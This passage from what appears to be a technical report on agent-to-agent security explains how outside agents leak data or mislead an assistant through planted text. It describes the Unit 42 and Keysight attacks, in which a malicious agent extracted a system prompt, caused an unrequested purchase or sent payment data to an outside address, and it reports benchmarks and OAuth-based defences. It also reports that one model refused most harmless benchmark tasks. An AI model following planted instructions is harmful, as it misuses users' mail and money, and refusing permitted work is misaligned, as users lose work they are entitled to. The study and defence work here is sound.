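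Agents can also leak private facts through hints. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each with private facts. A model judged from the transcript whether a reader could infer those facts. Even agents told which facts to protect leaked between 25% (GPT-5) and 56% (GPT-4) of them. Most of these leaks were partial. GPT-5 fully revealed only 5% of its facts but hinted at another 20%.

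Task completion scores generally rose with leakage. However, the researchers designed the negotiations so that the private facts mattered to the outcome, which made withholding them a disadvantage. A travel agent, by contrast, can usually book a hotel without knowing why Ana is going.

### Leaks without an attacker

Assistants also overshare when nobody is trying to trick them. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models released in 2024. A coordinating agent gave work to another agent in the same system. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive facts, but the task needed only three. A run counted as a leak if it exposed even one fact the task didn't need.

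Messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and final answers to users leaked in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory wasn't, so checking only the answers would have missed those leaks. The message rate was 69.3% in runs without attacks, although one passage in the paper attributes the high rate to the runs with attacks. A more likely cause is that agents tend to pass on the full context of a task when they delegate it.

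These figures don't apply directly to Ana's call because both agents belonged to one system, and El Yagoubi and colleagues say that oversharing between trusted agents isn't necessarily a breach. A smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, is closer to her case. The agents sent unfiltered sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios.

Newer models do better but still leak. Gupta and colleagues tested eight, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that agents could complete without any improper disclosure. With one agent per user and a strong privacy instruction, the share of facts inappropriate to disclose that leaked in at least one of three runs ranged from 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 47.5% for Kimi K2.5. Claude Fable 5.1 leaked 11.4%.

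The kind of information that leaks has changed too. When a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had access to everything, it leaked only 0.2% of personal facts that had no bearing on the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't. An assistant like this would almost certainly leave Ana's family news out of a hotel request, but it might well give her knee as the reason she needs extra legroom.

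### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to tell the model to protect privacy. In a set of El Yagoubi and colleagues' scenarios without attacks, this instruction cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory fell only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final answers cut leaks there to 1% but did not reduce leaks in messages, which it didn't check. The researchers then built a filter that removes unneeded facts from messages and memory. It worked much better, but some tasks failed because the agents needed to share information. Blocking all sensitive data disrupted tasks far more. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, agents completed only 35% to 65% of their tasks under that restriction.

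Filters also have to recognise paraphrases. About 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected were reworded facts, such as a description of an illness in place of its medical code. Software that searches for card numbers and other fixed patterns would miss these.

Abdelnabi and colleagues combine two filters, which they call firewalls. One sits between the user's data and the assistant and replaces exact facts with general ones. The assistant receives "departing from the Paris area" instead of a home address, so it can't reveal the address to the outside agent. This filter applies rules for the type of task and never receives the outside agent's messages, so a persuasive request can't influence it.

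The other filter turns the outside agent's messages into structured data. A language model extracts items such as price, dates and star rating, and ordinary code discards anything that doesn't fit the permitted fields. If the travel agent asks for Ana's prescriptions and gives a convincing reason, the assistant receives neither the request nor the reason, because there is no permitted field for them.

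The table gives the measured effects and trade-offs of each defence in its own setting. The tests counted leakage and success differently, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence and test | Leakage before and after | Task performance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to protect named facts, GPT-4 (Juneja and colleagues) | 61.4% to 56.0% of private facts | 13.5% to 9.2% of negotiations reached agreement |
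| Redaction of messages and memory (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 31.5% to 2.4% internal leakage | 78.6% to 73.9% of tasks succeeded |
| General data only, GPT-5 in travel (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | 88.5% to 29.3% of attacks succeeded | 96.6% to 98.8% of plan parts completed |
| Structured messages only, same test | 88.5% to 20.7% | 96.6% to 95.6% |
| General data and structured messages, same test | 88.5% to 7.8% | 96.6% to 95.6% |
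| Privasis, a filter on gathered facts, GPT-5.6 Sol (Gupta and colleagues) | 24.8% to 6% of inappropriate facts | 97.0% to 74.6% of needed facts gathered |
| PrivacyChecker, a similar filter, same test | 24.8% to 6% | 97.0% to 77.9% |

The firewalls barely reduced GPT-5's performance in travel planning, but the effect varied by model. The share of plan parts completed fell from 90.5% to 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rose from 83.1% to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that less irrelevant data and fewer distracting messages helped the assistants stay on task.

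Sending general data also protected users much better than an all-or-nothing filter, which passes each item in full or blocks it. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted such a filter from earlier work and tested it on half of the travel users. Attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time with that filter and 5.5% of the time with both firewalls. A booking needs the user's diet, dates and budget in some form, so a filter that checks only whether each item is relevant lets through all the detail.

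These results probably overstate somewhat how well the firewalls work, because a model wrote the rules from sample conversations that included some of the benchmark's own attacks. The rules still held up for users whose conversations the model hadn't seen. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 9.1% of the time for those users, compared with 6.4% for the others. Protection was weaker outside travel, and an average of 16.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded across all three subjects. Most of the remaining leaks were answers with slightly too much detail.

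Travel also suits this approach unusually well, because most of what a travel agent needs to say fits into fields such as dates, prices and room types. If Ana's assistant asked an outside agent to help draft a contract, much of the exchange would have to be free text, and a fixed form would either block useful material or let too much through. The assistant could still replace exact facts with general ones, but somebody would have to decide which details of the contract the other agent doesn't need.

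## Replies: how a called agent can misuse the caller's own permissions

If the travel agent's reply contains text that the assistant's model mistakes for an instruction, the assistant may forward one of Ana's private messages or buy something she never asked for. The travel agent needs no token for this and almost no information about her.

The token limits that protect against theft don't help much here, because the assistant makes the harmful request itself. It holds the key to any key-bound token, and it legitimately uses Ana's mail for other jobs. The mail server receives a valid request from the usual program for an action that Ana's employer allows.

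### A compiler that overwrote a billing file

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file of its own, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which included the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information.

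The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to show which one a request relied on. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. If the compiler refused to write to its home directory, it could block people with proper access who wanted output there. If it refused the billing file by name, programmers would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

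Tymshare's system relied on ambient authority, which means that a program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on which program made it. An agent's tools often work in the same way. The model writes the name of a tool and some inputs, such as a recipient and a message, and the surrounding software attaches the token. Any text that changes what the model writes therefore changes how the assistant uses its tokens.

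In Ana's case, the deputy is her assistant, and the authority is its access to her mail, calendar and money. The party misleading it is the travel agent, or whoever planted text in the data the travel agent passes on. Here the deputy made the call, whereas in Hardy's example the party that started the program also misled it.

Some writers reserve the term for cases closer to Hardy's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent to act for it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it only when the user lacks the permission, as when an employee asks an agent with access to personnel records for everyone's salary. An agent can prevent that by checking the employee's rights, but the same check would not protect Ana, who is allowed to read her own mail.

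### How this differs from theft and from a wrong answer

A thief with a stolen token makes requests directly, and revoking the token stops them. When a reply misleads the assistant, the mail server's log shows only requests from the assistant. Revoking its token would stop the misuse, but also all of its legitimate work. To find out what happened, the employer needs a record of what the model read before it acted.

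Ana's assistant becomes a confused deputy when a reply leads it to use its authority for something her trip doesn't call for, such as sending her mail to a stranger. A wrong answer does a different kind of harm. If the travel agent quotes $900 for a $700 hotel, Ana overpays, but her assistant is still using its authority to book her trip.

Some cases fall in between, such as when the travel agent supplies a false account number for the hotel deposit. Ana asked for the payment, and only the account is wrong. False data like this is harder to stop than a planted instruction, because the assistant has to use the data to do its job.

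### Unit 42's demonstrations with a financial assistant

In October 2025, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 published two attacks on a financial assistant that used A2A. In both, a user asked the financial assistant for news, and it passed the request to a research assistant that Unit 42 had made malicious.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked follow-up questions that looked harmless. The financial assistant's answers disclosed its system instructions, its tool descriptions and the whole session history. The history was sensitive because the user had asked about an investment portfolio earlier in the session. This leak resembles those that privacy benchmarks measure.

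In the second demonstration, the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not requested. The research assistant also delivered the news summary, so a user with an ordinary chat window would have seen only the expected answer. This attack assumed that the attacker knew which tools the financial assistant had, information the first attack could reveal.

Both demonstrations were proofs of concept, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often they would. Unit 42 had not seen such attacks in the wild and found no flaw in A2A itself. It attributes the problem to the trust agents place in one another, which could be exploited in any protocol that keeps a conversation going.

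Unit 42 considers A2A more exposed than MCP because MCP servers typically keep no session and run no model, though a tool's operator could add both.

One defence Unit 42 suggests is to compare each incoming message with the user's original request and end the conversation if it drifts off topic. This should catch a travel agent that starts discussing share purchases. It is less likely to catch a request for Ana's passport details, which is on topic even if the travel agent doesn't need them yet.

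### A misleading Agent Card

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, describes a simulated assistant that collected Agent Cards in advance and used them to decide where to send work. One card's description contained planted instructions. When a user asked for a hotel and supplied a name, travel details and payment card details, the assistant sent all of this to an outside address, then passed the booking to the hotel agent as normal.

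The test design made this outcome more likely. The assistant put the unchanged text of every card it had collected into its model's context, next to the user's payment details. The model also had general tools for sending data to web addresses and running code. Without such tools, it would have had no obvious way to send the data out, even if it followed the planted text.

Keysight's article describes one scenario, gives no success rate and promotes a product that simulates the attack. The result is good evidence against building an assistant this way, but it doesn't show how many real assistants are built like that. Loading every card at once could also let a planted description influence requests that the assistant would never have sent to that agent.

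### The argument for capabilities

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies an object and also carries permission to use it. His argument can be set out in four premises:

1. The compiler went wrong because the customer supplied only a file name, and the compiler supplied the permission.
2. If the customer has to supply a capability instead, the permission comes with the request.
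3. Customers can supply only the capabilities they have, and a customer with no right to the billing file has none for it.
4. The compiler uses the customer's capability for debugging output and its own capability for statistics.

So debugging output can't reach the billing file, and nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden names. Ana seems protected for the same reason, since the travel agent has no capability for her mail and can't supply one with its reply.

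The problem is the fourth premise. A compiler's programmer decides in advance which capability each line of code uses, and no input changes that, whereas the language model in Ana's assistant chooses each time, after reading the reply. If the model holds capabilities for mail, calendar and payments, planted text can lead it to choose the one for mail, and the mail server will accept it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes agents from older systems because an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and because the harmful request arrives inside a document or reply rather than as an explicit call.

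Capabilities don't protect a model that holds several of them and reads untrusted text, but they can still protect Ana if the component that reads the reply never holds the capability for her mail. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) builds such a system on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The agent runs in an isolated compartment, and even if planted text changes which functions the model tries to call, the kernel allows only those for which the compartment holds a capability.

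Somebody still has to choose those functions before the task starts, and the model can misuse any function the task needs. Hardy also warns that systems that added capabilities to older permission schemes sometimes got the disadvantages of both. For example, a capability limited to one mail folder adds no protection if the assistant also has Ana's general login.

### Removing tools during an outside call

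An easier way to limit the assistant is to remove the tools it doesn't need. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a tool filter that does this. A model reads the user's task and the full list of tools and picks the relevant ones, and the assistant runs with only those. The model picks the tools before the assistant reads any outside data, so text planted in that data can't influence the choice.

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that its tools return. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on 76 of its tasks. With the tool filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 40.2% when the only defence was labelling untrusted text. With the filter and no attack, the agent completed 69.7%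 of tasks, about the same as the 67.1% it completed with no defence. A classifier that looked for planted instructions stopped nearly as many attacks, but task completion fell to 42.1%.

The filter works only if the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's 144 banking task-attack pairs on roughly this basis. In 97, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a sensible plan for the task. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attacker needed. The same is true when an assistant has to pay a hotel deposit.

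Calls to outside agents allow a stricter version. Ana's assistant doesn't need to pay anyone while it discusses hotels, so its developer could remove every tool except the connection to the travel agent until the conversation ends. But if the travel agent's replies are still in the model's context when the developer restores the payment tool, text planted in those replies can still take effect. The developer should start the payment step in a fresh context and carry over only the hotel, dates and price.

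*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a more extreme design, in which the model chooses an action and never sees the result. Text planted in a result can't affect such a model, but the model also can't compare offers, such as hotel quotes, because it never sees them.

### Separating the plan from the data

Zhou and Zhang argue that outside information may influence an agent's decisions but should not give the agent authority. A price from the travel agent should affect which hotel the assistant books, but nothing in the reply should affect whether the assistant opens Ana's mail. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, enforces a version of this principle with ordinary software.

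*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The privileged model never reads untrusted text. A "quarantined" model reads that text and extracts values from it, such as a price, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before every tool call, it checks those labels against the security rules.

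For Ana's trip, the program might request offers, extract the cheapest price and book that hotel if it costs at most $1,200. If a reply contains an instruction to forward her mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program has no step that sends mail.

This protection depends on the privileged model's inputs being trustworthy, including its tool descriptions. If a developer copied the travel agent's card into those descriptions, the planted text would reach the model that writes the plan. Somebody at Ana's employer therefore has to write the description, or check it before the model receives it.

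The travel agent can still influence the values in the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses the term branch steering for attacks that trigger a harmful option already in the plan. The travel agent could attack Ana's assistant this way by reporting a false price of $1,199.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against false data. Attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% with the two models separated but no label checks. Adding the normal checks reduced this only to 23.1%, because values lost their "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted them. A stricter version stopped every attack, but according to the paper, complete rules are much harder to write for real systems.

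Strict checks also make the agent less useful. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, three times each, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. Some tasks require actions the rules forbid, such as making a payment based on the contents of a file.

In their own agent, Randori, the plan can specify in advance which untrusted data a sensitive step will use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved one task, in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file specified and the attacker replaced the file. Ana would create the same problem by telling her assistant to pay whatever the travel agent invoiced.

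CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require that something happen later. For example, Ana's employer might want every room the assistant reserves to be eventually booked or released. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan for requirements like this before any tool runs, and returns a failed plan to the model for repair. It can reject some safe plans because it only approximates what happens in loops.

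### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent with separate copies of CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator's message to the notification agent included the summary, which carried the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the details to the outside address.

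Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. This could happen within Ana's company if her assistant pasted the travel agent's reply into a request to the company's payment agent.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call one channel for instructions and another for values that never reach the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and running 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table lists results for no CaMeL, separate CaMeL for each agent, and multi-CaMeL, in that order.

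| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5%, 0.0% | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4%, 0.0% | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% |

Ordinary CaMeL produced most of the improvement in security, and most of the improvement was in two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the defence seems hardly worth using with that model on this benchmark. However, the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

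It is hard to tell from the table how much CaMeL reduces task completion for the strongest models, because Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, either form of CaMeL lowered completion only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most failures happened because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In some runs of another benchmark, a called agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the caller continued without detecting the substitution. Ana's assistant could book the wrong nights in the same way.

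Some later designs lose less task performance. *Twin Agent* (2026), which also separates privileges, reports almost no successful attacks and slightly better performance than an undefended agent, possibly because its model reads a shorter, cleaner context.

### Restricting the form of replies

A plan written in advance suits a job with predictable steps, but a conversation with a travel agent is often unpredictable. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that plan-first defences assume the user's request is enough to determine the agent's actions. When the travel agent asks which airport Ana prefers, the assistant ought to look it up, even though she never mentioned airports.

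Their filter on incoming messages turns each reply into a fixed set of fields, so the assistant can react to such questions without reading the travel agent's own words. The researchers tested the filter against privacy leaks and also against attacks that tried to change the user's preferences, disrupt the service or cause unauthorised actions. In travel planning, it cut the success rate of these attacks against GPT-5 from 55.3% to 1.1%, while the share of plan parts completed fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. When the researchers added the filter on outgoing data, 3.3% of attacks succeeded, but the difference from 1.1% is too small to mean much.

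Hotel names are hard to filter this way because no fixed list can contain them all and an attacker could hide text in one. The software therefore replaces each name with a label such as "hotel_1" before the assistant's model reads the message, and restores the real name in messages to the travel agent. Planted text might still mislead the model that fills in the fields, but at worst the assistant receives wrong values in permitted fields.

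Wrong values can still cost Ana money. A false price in the right format passes every check and may lead the assistant to book a worse hotel. That is a much smaller problem than a reply that can make the assistant send her mail to a stranger. Her employer can reduce the risk further by comparing offers from several agents and having the payment software refuse anything above $1,200.

For a trip, restricted replies combined with a separate payment step are probably the best choice, since the outside agent rarely needs to send anything that doesn't fit in a field. An assistant that negotiates a contract has to handle free text, so the model that reads the other side's wording should have no tools. The assistant should treat that model's output as data, even when it looks like sensible advice about what to do next.

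## Onward delegation: what the called agent may pass on, and in whose name

Ana's employer approved the travel company, but the travel company chose the hotel agent. The travel agent also decides what to hand over when it calls the hotel agent.

### Passing on a task, information or authority

If the travel agent asks the hotel agent for a room for three nights from 9 March, it passes on a task. If it adds Ana's name and her need to avoid stairs, it also passes on information. If it sends a token that lets the hotel agent add the booking to her calendar, it passes on authority. One message can pass on all three, but the hotel agent can search for rooms without knowing who the guest is, and it can know her name without being able to change anything in her accounts.

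Once the travel company has Ana's details, nothing technical stops it from forwarding them, so the employer has to rely on a contract or on having sent few details. The employer can more easily control authority over her calendar, because any new calendar token has to come from the authorization server it uses. The employer can therefore decide whether a hotel agent that it didn't choose gets a token, unless the travel agent forwards a bearer token it already has.

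An agent can also use another agent's authority without receiving its token. The hotel agent might ask the travel agent to add an event to Ana's calendar, and the travel agent might do so with its own token. The hotel agent has then used the calendar indirectly, and the travel agent risks becoming a confused deputy. The calendar can't detect that a second company was involved.

### Acting as Ana or acting for Ana

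An agent that uses Ana's authority can act in her name alone or in both her name and its own. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation.

With impersonation, the travel agent's token identifies only Ana, so the calendar treats the agent's requests as hers and logs them under her name. With delegation, the token identifies both Ana and the travel agent, so the calendar can detect that an agent is acting for her.

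Jones and colleagues point out that an authorization server can limit impersonation by scope or time, or even to a single use. A narrow impersonation token can therefore be safer than a broad delegation token.

With impersonation, the employer can't treat the agent differently from the person. For example, it can't let Ana delete meetings while forbidding agents to do so. If forty events disappear overnight, the employer can't tell from the calendar's log whether Ana or a program deleted them.

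### How token exchange works

RFC 8693 sets out how a program can trade one token for another. If the travel agent needs to add flights to Ana's calendar directly, the exchange could go like this:

1. Ana's assistant gets a token that identifies Ana from her employer's authorization server, and gives it to the travel agent. The token's audience is the authorization server itself, so the calendar would refuse it.
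2. The travel agent sends that token to the authorization server as the subject token, which identifies the person it wants to act for. It also sends an actor token, which identifies the travel agent, and asks for permission to add events to the calendar.
3. The authorization server authenticates the travel agent, validates both tokens and applies its own rules.
4. If the rules allow the request, the server issues a new token with Ana as the subject, the travel agent as the actor and the calendar as the audience.
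5. The travel agent uses the new token at the calendar.

The actor token is optional. In the standard's examples, a request without one can produce only impersonation. Even when the server receives both a subject token and an actor token, it decides whether the token it issues will identify the agent.

Ana's token can inform the server's decision in step 3. The facts recorded in a token are called claims, and a "may act" claim identifies a party that may act for the subject. If this claim identifies the travel agent, the server can refuse the same token from anyone else. But the claim only identifies the party, so it can't give the travel agent a separate deadline or restrict it to the calendar. The standard also has no rule for tokens that lack the claim, so a server may allow the exchange anyway.

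RFC 8693 leaves most of the limits to the server. It suggests narrow scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse but doesn't require the new token to permit less than the old one. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so if Ana's employer revokes the original, the travel agent's calendar token may keep working unless somebody has built a way to revoke it too.

Authenticating the travel agent is particularly important because, as Jones and colleagues warn, a server that skips this step lets anyone with a stolen token exchange it for others. A thief could then gain authority through an exchange that is meant to restrict it.

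### A token for the hotel agent

The hotel agent can repeat the exchange with a token it receives from the travel agent. The authorization server puts the hotel agent in the actor claim and moves the earlier actors one level down. If the assistant, the travel agent and the hotel agent have each taken a turn, a simplified version of the final token looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-authorization-server",
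  "aud": "calendar",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "add-events",
  "exp": "2 March, 10:10",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "office-assistant"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first five lines give the issuer, the audience, the subject, the scope and the expiry time. The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the agent that acted first. A real token gives the expiry time as a count of seconds, and the issuer normally signs the token so that any changes can be detected. The token may also need to record who issued each agent's name, since two companies could each have a "hotel-agent".

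The calendar may use only the top-level claims and the current actor to decide whether to allow a request. In this example, those are Ana, the scope, the audience, the expiry time and the hotel agent. Jones and colleagues describe the earlier actors as "informational only", and the standard forbids servers from using them in access decisions.

One advantage of this rule is that an agent can't gain rights from the other agents in the chain. If the calendar trusted requests more when the office assistant appeared in the chain, every agent that the assistant's task reached would benefit from that trust.

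But the rule also prevents the calendar from using the chain to shut out a compromised intermediary. Say the employer learns at 10:05 that an intruder controls the travel agent. The authorization server can refuse the travel agent's next exchange, because the travel agent is the party making the request. A calendar that follows the standard still has to accept the hotel agent's token until 10:10, unless the employer revokes the token or blocks the hotel agent.

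### When an agent pauses to ask for permission

Token exchange works best when somebody has foreseen that an agent will need access, but often nobody has. For example, the hotel might ask for a deposit halfway through the booking. To collect it, the hotel agent might need a token for the employer's payment service.

The hotel agent can then pause its task and ask for the token, which the A2A Protocol calls in-task authorization. The travel agent has no payment token, so it pauses its own task and passes the request to Ana's assistant. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes such a request as moving up the chain until it reaches somebody who can decide, here probably Ana.

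Sending the payment token back is riskier. If the assistant puts it in a message to the travel agent, and the travel agent forwards it, both outside companies have a copy. In a longer chain, each agent between Ana and the hotel could read the token, even if the connections are encrypted. If it is a bearer token, each of them could also spend her employer's money.

Some A2A software puts credentials in messages. A 2025 version of the A2A specification had the caller obtain the new credential separately, but allowed it to pass the credential as message data if the called agent was going to use it. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, for version 0.3.0 of the protocol, checks the message body for the second token and requests one if it is missing. A token in the body, unlike one in a header, may end up in a language model's context, and the model could repeat it in a later message.

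It would be safer for the authorization server to issue the token directly to the hotel agent, or for the assistant to pay the deposit itself. If the token has to pass through the travel agent, the server can tie it to the hotel agent's key so that the travel agent can't use it.

A direct request from the hotel agent to the authorization server would also prevent a compromised travel agent from altering the request. When the request goes through the travel agent, the assistant sees only that agent's version. The travel agent could ask for $900 when the hotel wanted $200, and Ana would have no way to compare the two.

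According to AGNTCY, A2A 1.0 deliberately doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. If Ana approves a hotel deposit, the protocol doesn't specify whether the hotel agent may charge her employer again when she extends her stay, whether the permission ends with the task, or how the hotel agent would learn that she had withdrawn it.

AGNTCY, which has its own identity system to promote, argues that filling this gap requires verifiable agent identities and permissions tied to a task. Tying permissions to a task makes sense, because the hotel agent could use a general permission for the next booking as well. Unlike a "yes" in a message, which settles none of these questions, an OAuth token can settle at least some of them through its scope and lifetime.

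### Transaction tokens inside one company

A request can also pass through many programs within a single company. At the travel company, it might go from a gateway to the travel agent, then to a booking service and a payment service. An intruder in any of them could try to change the amount or the customer before passing the request on.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. When a request arrives from outside, the gateway exchanges the request's access token for a transaction token, a signed record of the customer, the purpose and any details that should not change. In the draft's example, the details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and the token lasts six minutes. Each program passes the token on unchanged whenever it calls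 another.

For Ana's trip, the details could include the $1,200 limit that A2A's core data model has no field for. If an intruder in the booking service requested a $3,000 payment, the payment service could compare the request with the signed limit and refuse it.

The draft is stricter than RFC 8693 in several ways. The service that issues transaction tokens must not issue one with a wider scope than the incoming token, and it must reject a request if it can't determine the incoming scope. It may issue a replacement token partway through, but the replacement can't permit more actions than the token it replaces. A transaction token also can't contain the original access token, because an intruder could extract the access token and use it elsewhere.

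The ban on wider scopes can be hard to apply because a company's internal scopes can differ in wording and meaning from those it offers to outsiders. Someone at the travel company has to decide whether "reserve-room" is narrower than "manage-trips", and a wrong decision would widen every token issued under it.

Signing also protects details that were wrong from the start. The draft lets an internal program start a transaction and supply the details itself. If Ana's assistant did this after reading a false account number in the travel agent's reply, her employer's payment service would receive that number in a properly signed token. The employer should therefore take as many details as it can, such as the spending limit, from Ana's own request before the assistant reads any outside text.

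Anyone who steals a transaction token can reuse it until it expires. Programs can keep a list of the tokens they have already received and reject repeats, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always practical, for example when several copies of a program don't share memory.

Two further proposals apply the idea to agents. In *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens*, Liu and Yuan (2025) proposed recording the chain of A2A calls inside the token. Their draft covered only calls within trusted domains and expired in April 2026. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (April 2026), an individual proposal, would add one field for the agent and another for the person or system that set it to work. An agent that operates independently could leave the second field empty.

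### Crossing from one company to another

A transaction token is valid only inside the company that issued it, so the travel company can't use one to give the hotel agent any authority. For calls between companies, Tulshibagwale and colleagues refer implementers to a separate method.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes that method. If Ana's assistant needs access to her account with the travel company, it first asks her employer's authorization server for a grant, which is a signed statement addressed to the travel company's authorization server. The assistant takes the grant to that server, which checks the signature against the employer's public key and issues its own access token.

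Each company therefore issues the tokens for its own systems. A grant can be short-lived, lasting one minute in the draft's example. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to a single server. Otherwise the travel company's server could present Ana's grant to a third company and get access there.

The two servers need to trust each other before any of this works. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds on the trust many companies already have in an identity provider, a service that logs people in, often to many applications. If the travel company already accepts logins from the employer's provider, that provider can issue a grant that identifies both Ana and her assistant. This would supply the identity of the person behind a request, which Schifter found missing from A2A at Eon.

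The identity provider arranges this connection, so Ana doesn't approve it at the travel company. Parecki and colleagues explain that when a user connects two applications in the usual way, the identity provider can't see the connection. Under their method it can, so an employer could refuse connections it doesn't want. The disadvantage is that Ana may not know a connection exists. The travel company can still reject the grant or allow less than the assistant asked for.

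The hotel agent is a harder case because the hotel company may have no relationship with the employer's identity provider, and Ana may have no account with the hotel company. The grant also starts from proof of Ana's login, which the provider issues for the application she logged into, so the travel agent can't simply reuse it. McGuinness (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes a short-lived token that would let a program obtain an onward grant without asking the user to log in again, but it is mainly for use between applications that share an identity provider.

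For an ordinary trip, it is simpler to give the hotel agent no authority from Ana's employer. The travel company can book the room through its own account with the hotel, and the assistant can pay the travel company and update the calendar. The hotel agent still learns who is coming, but it receives no token for any of the employer's systems.

Most of these methods are not yet finished standards. The table gives the latest version of each main document. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it.

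| Document | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | RFC 8693 | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| Chaining across domains (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | Revision 17, 19 July 2026 | In the queue for publication as an RFC |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Revision 11, 30 July 2026 | Working group has reached consensus; submission for approval planned for December 2026 |
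| Identity assertion grant (Parecki and colleagues) | Revision 04, 21 May 2026 | Working-group draft with an expiry date of 22 November 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for A2A (Liu and Yuan) | Revision 00, 20 October 2025 | Expired in April 2026 |

### Does a complete record limit what agents can do?

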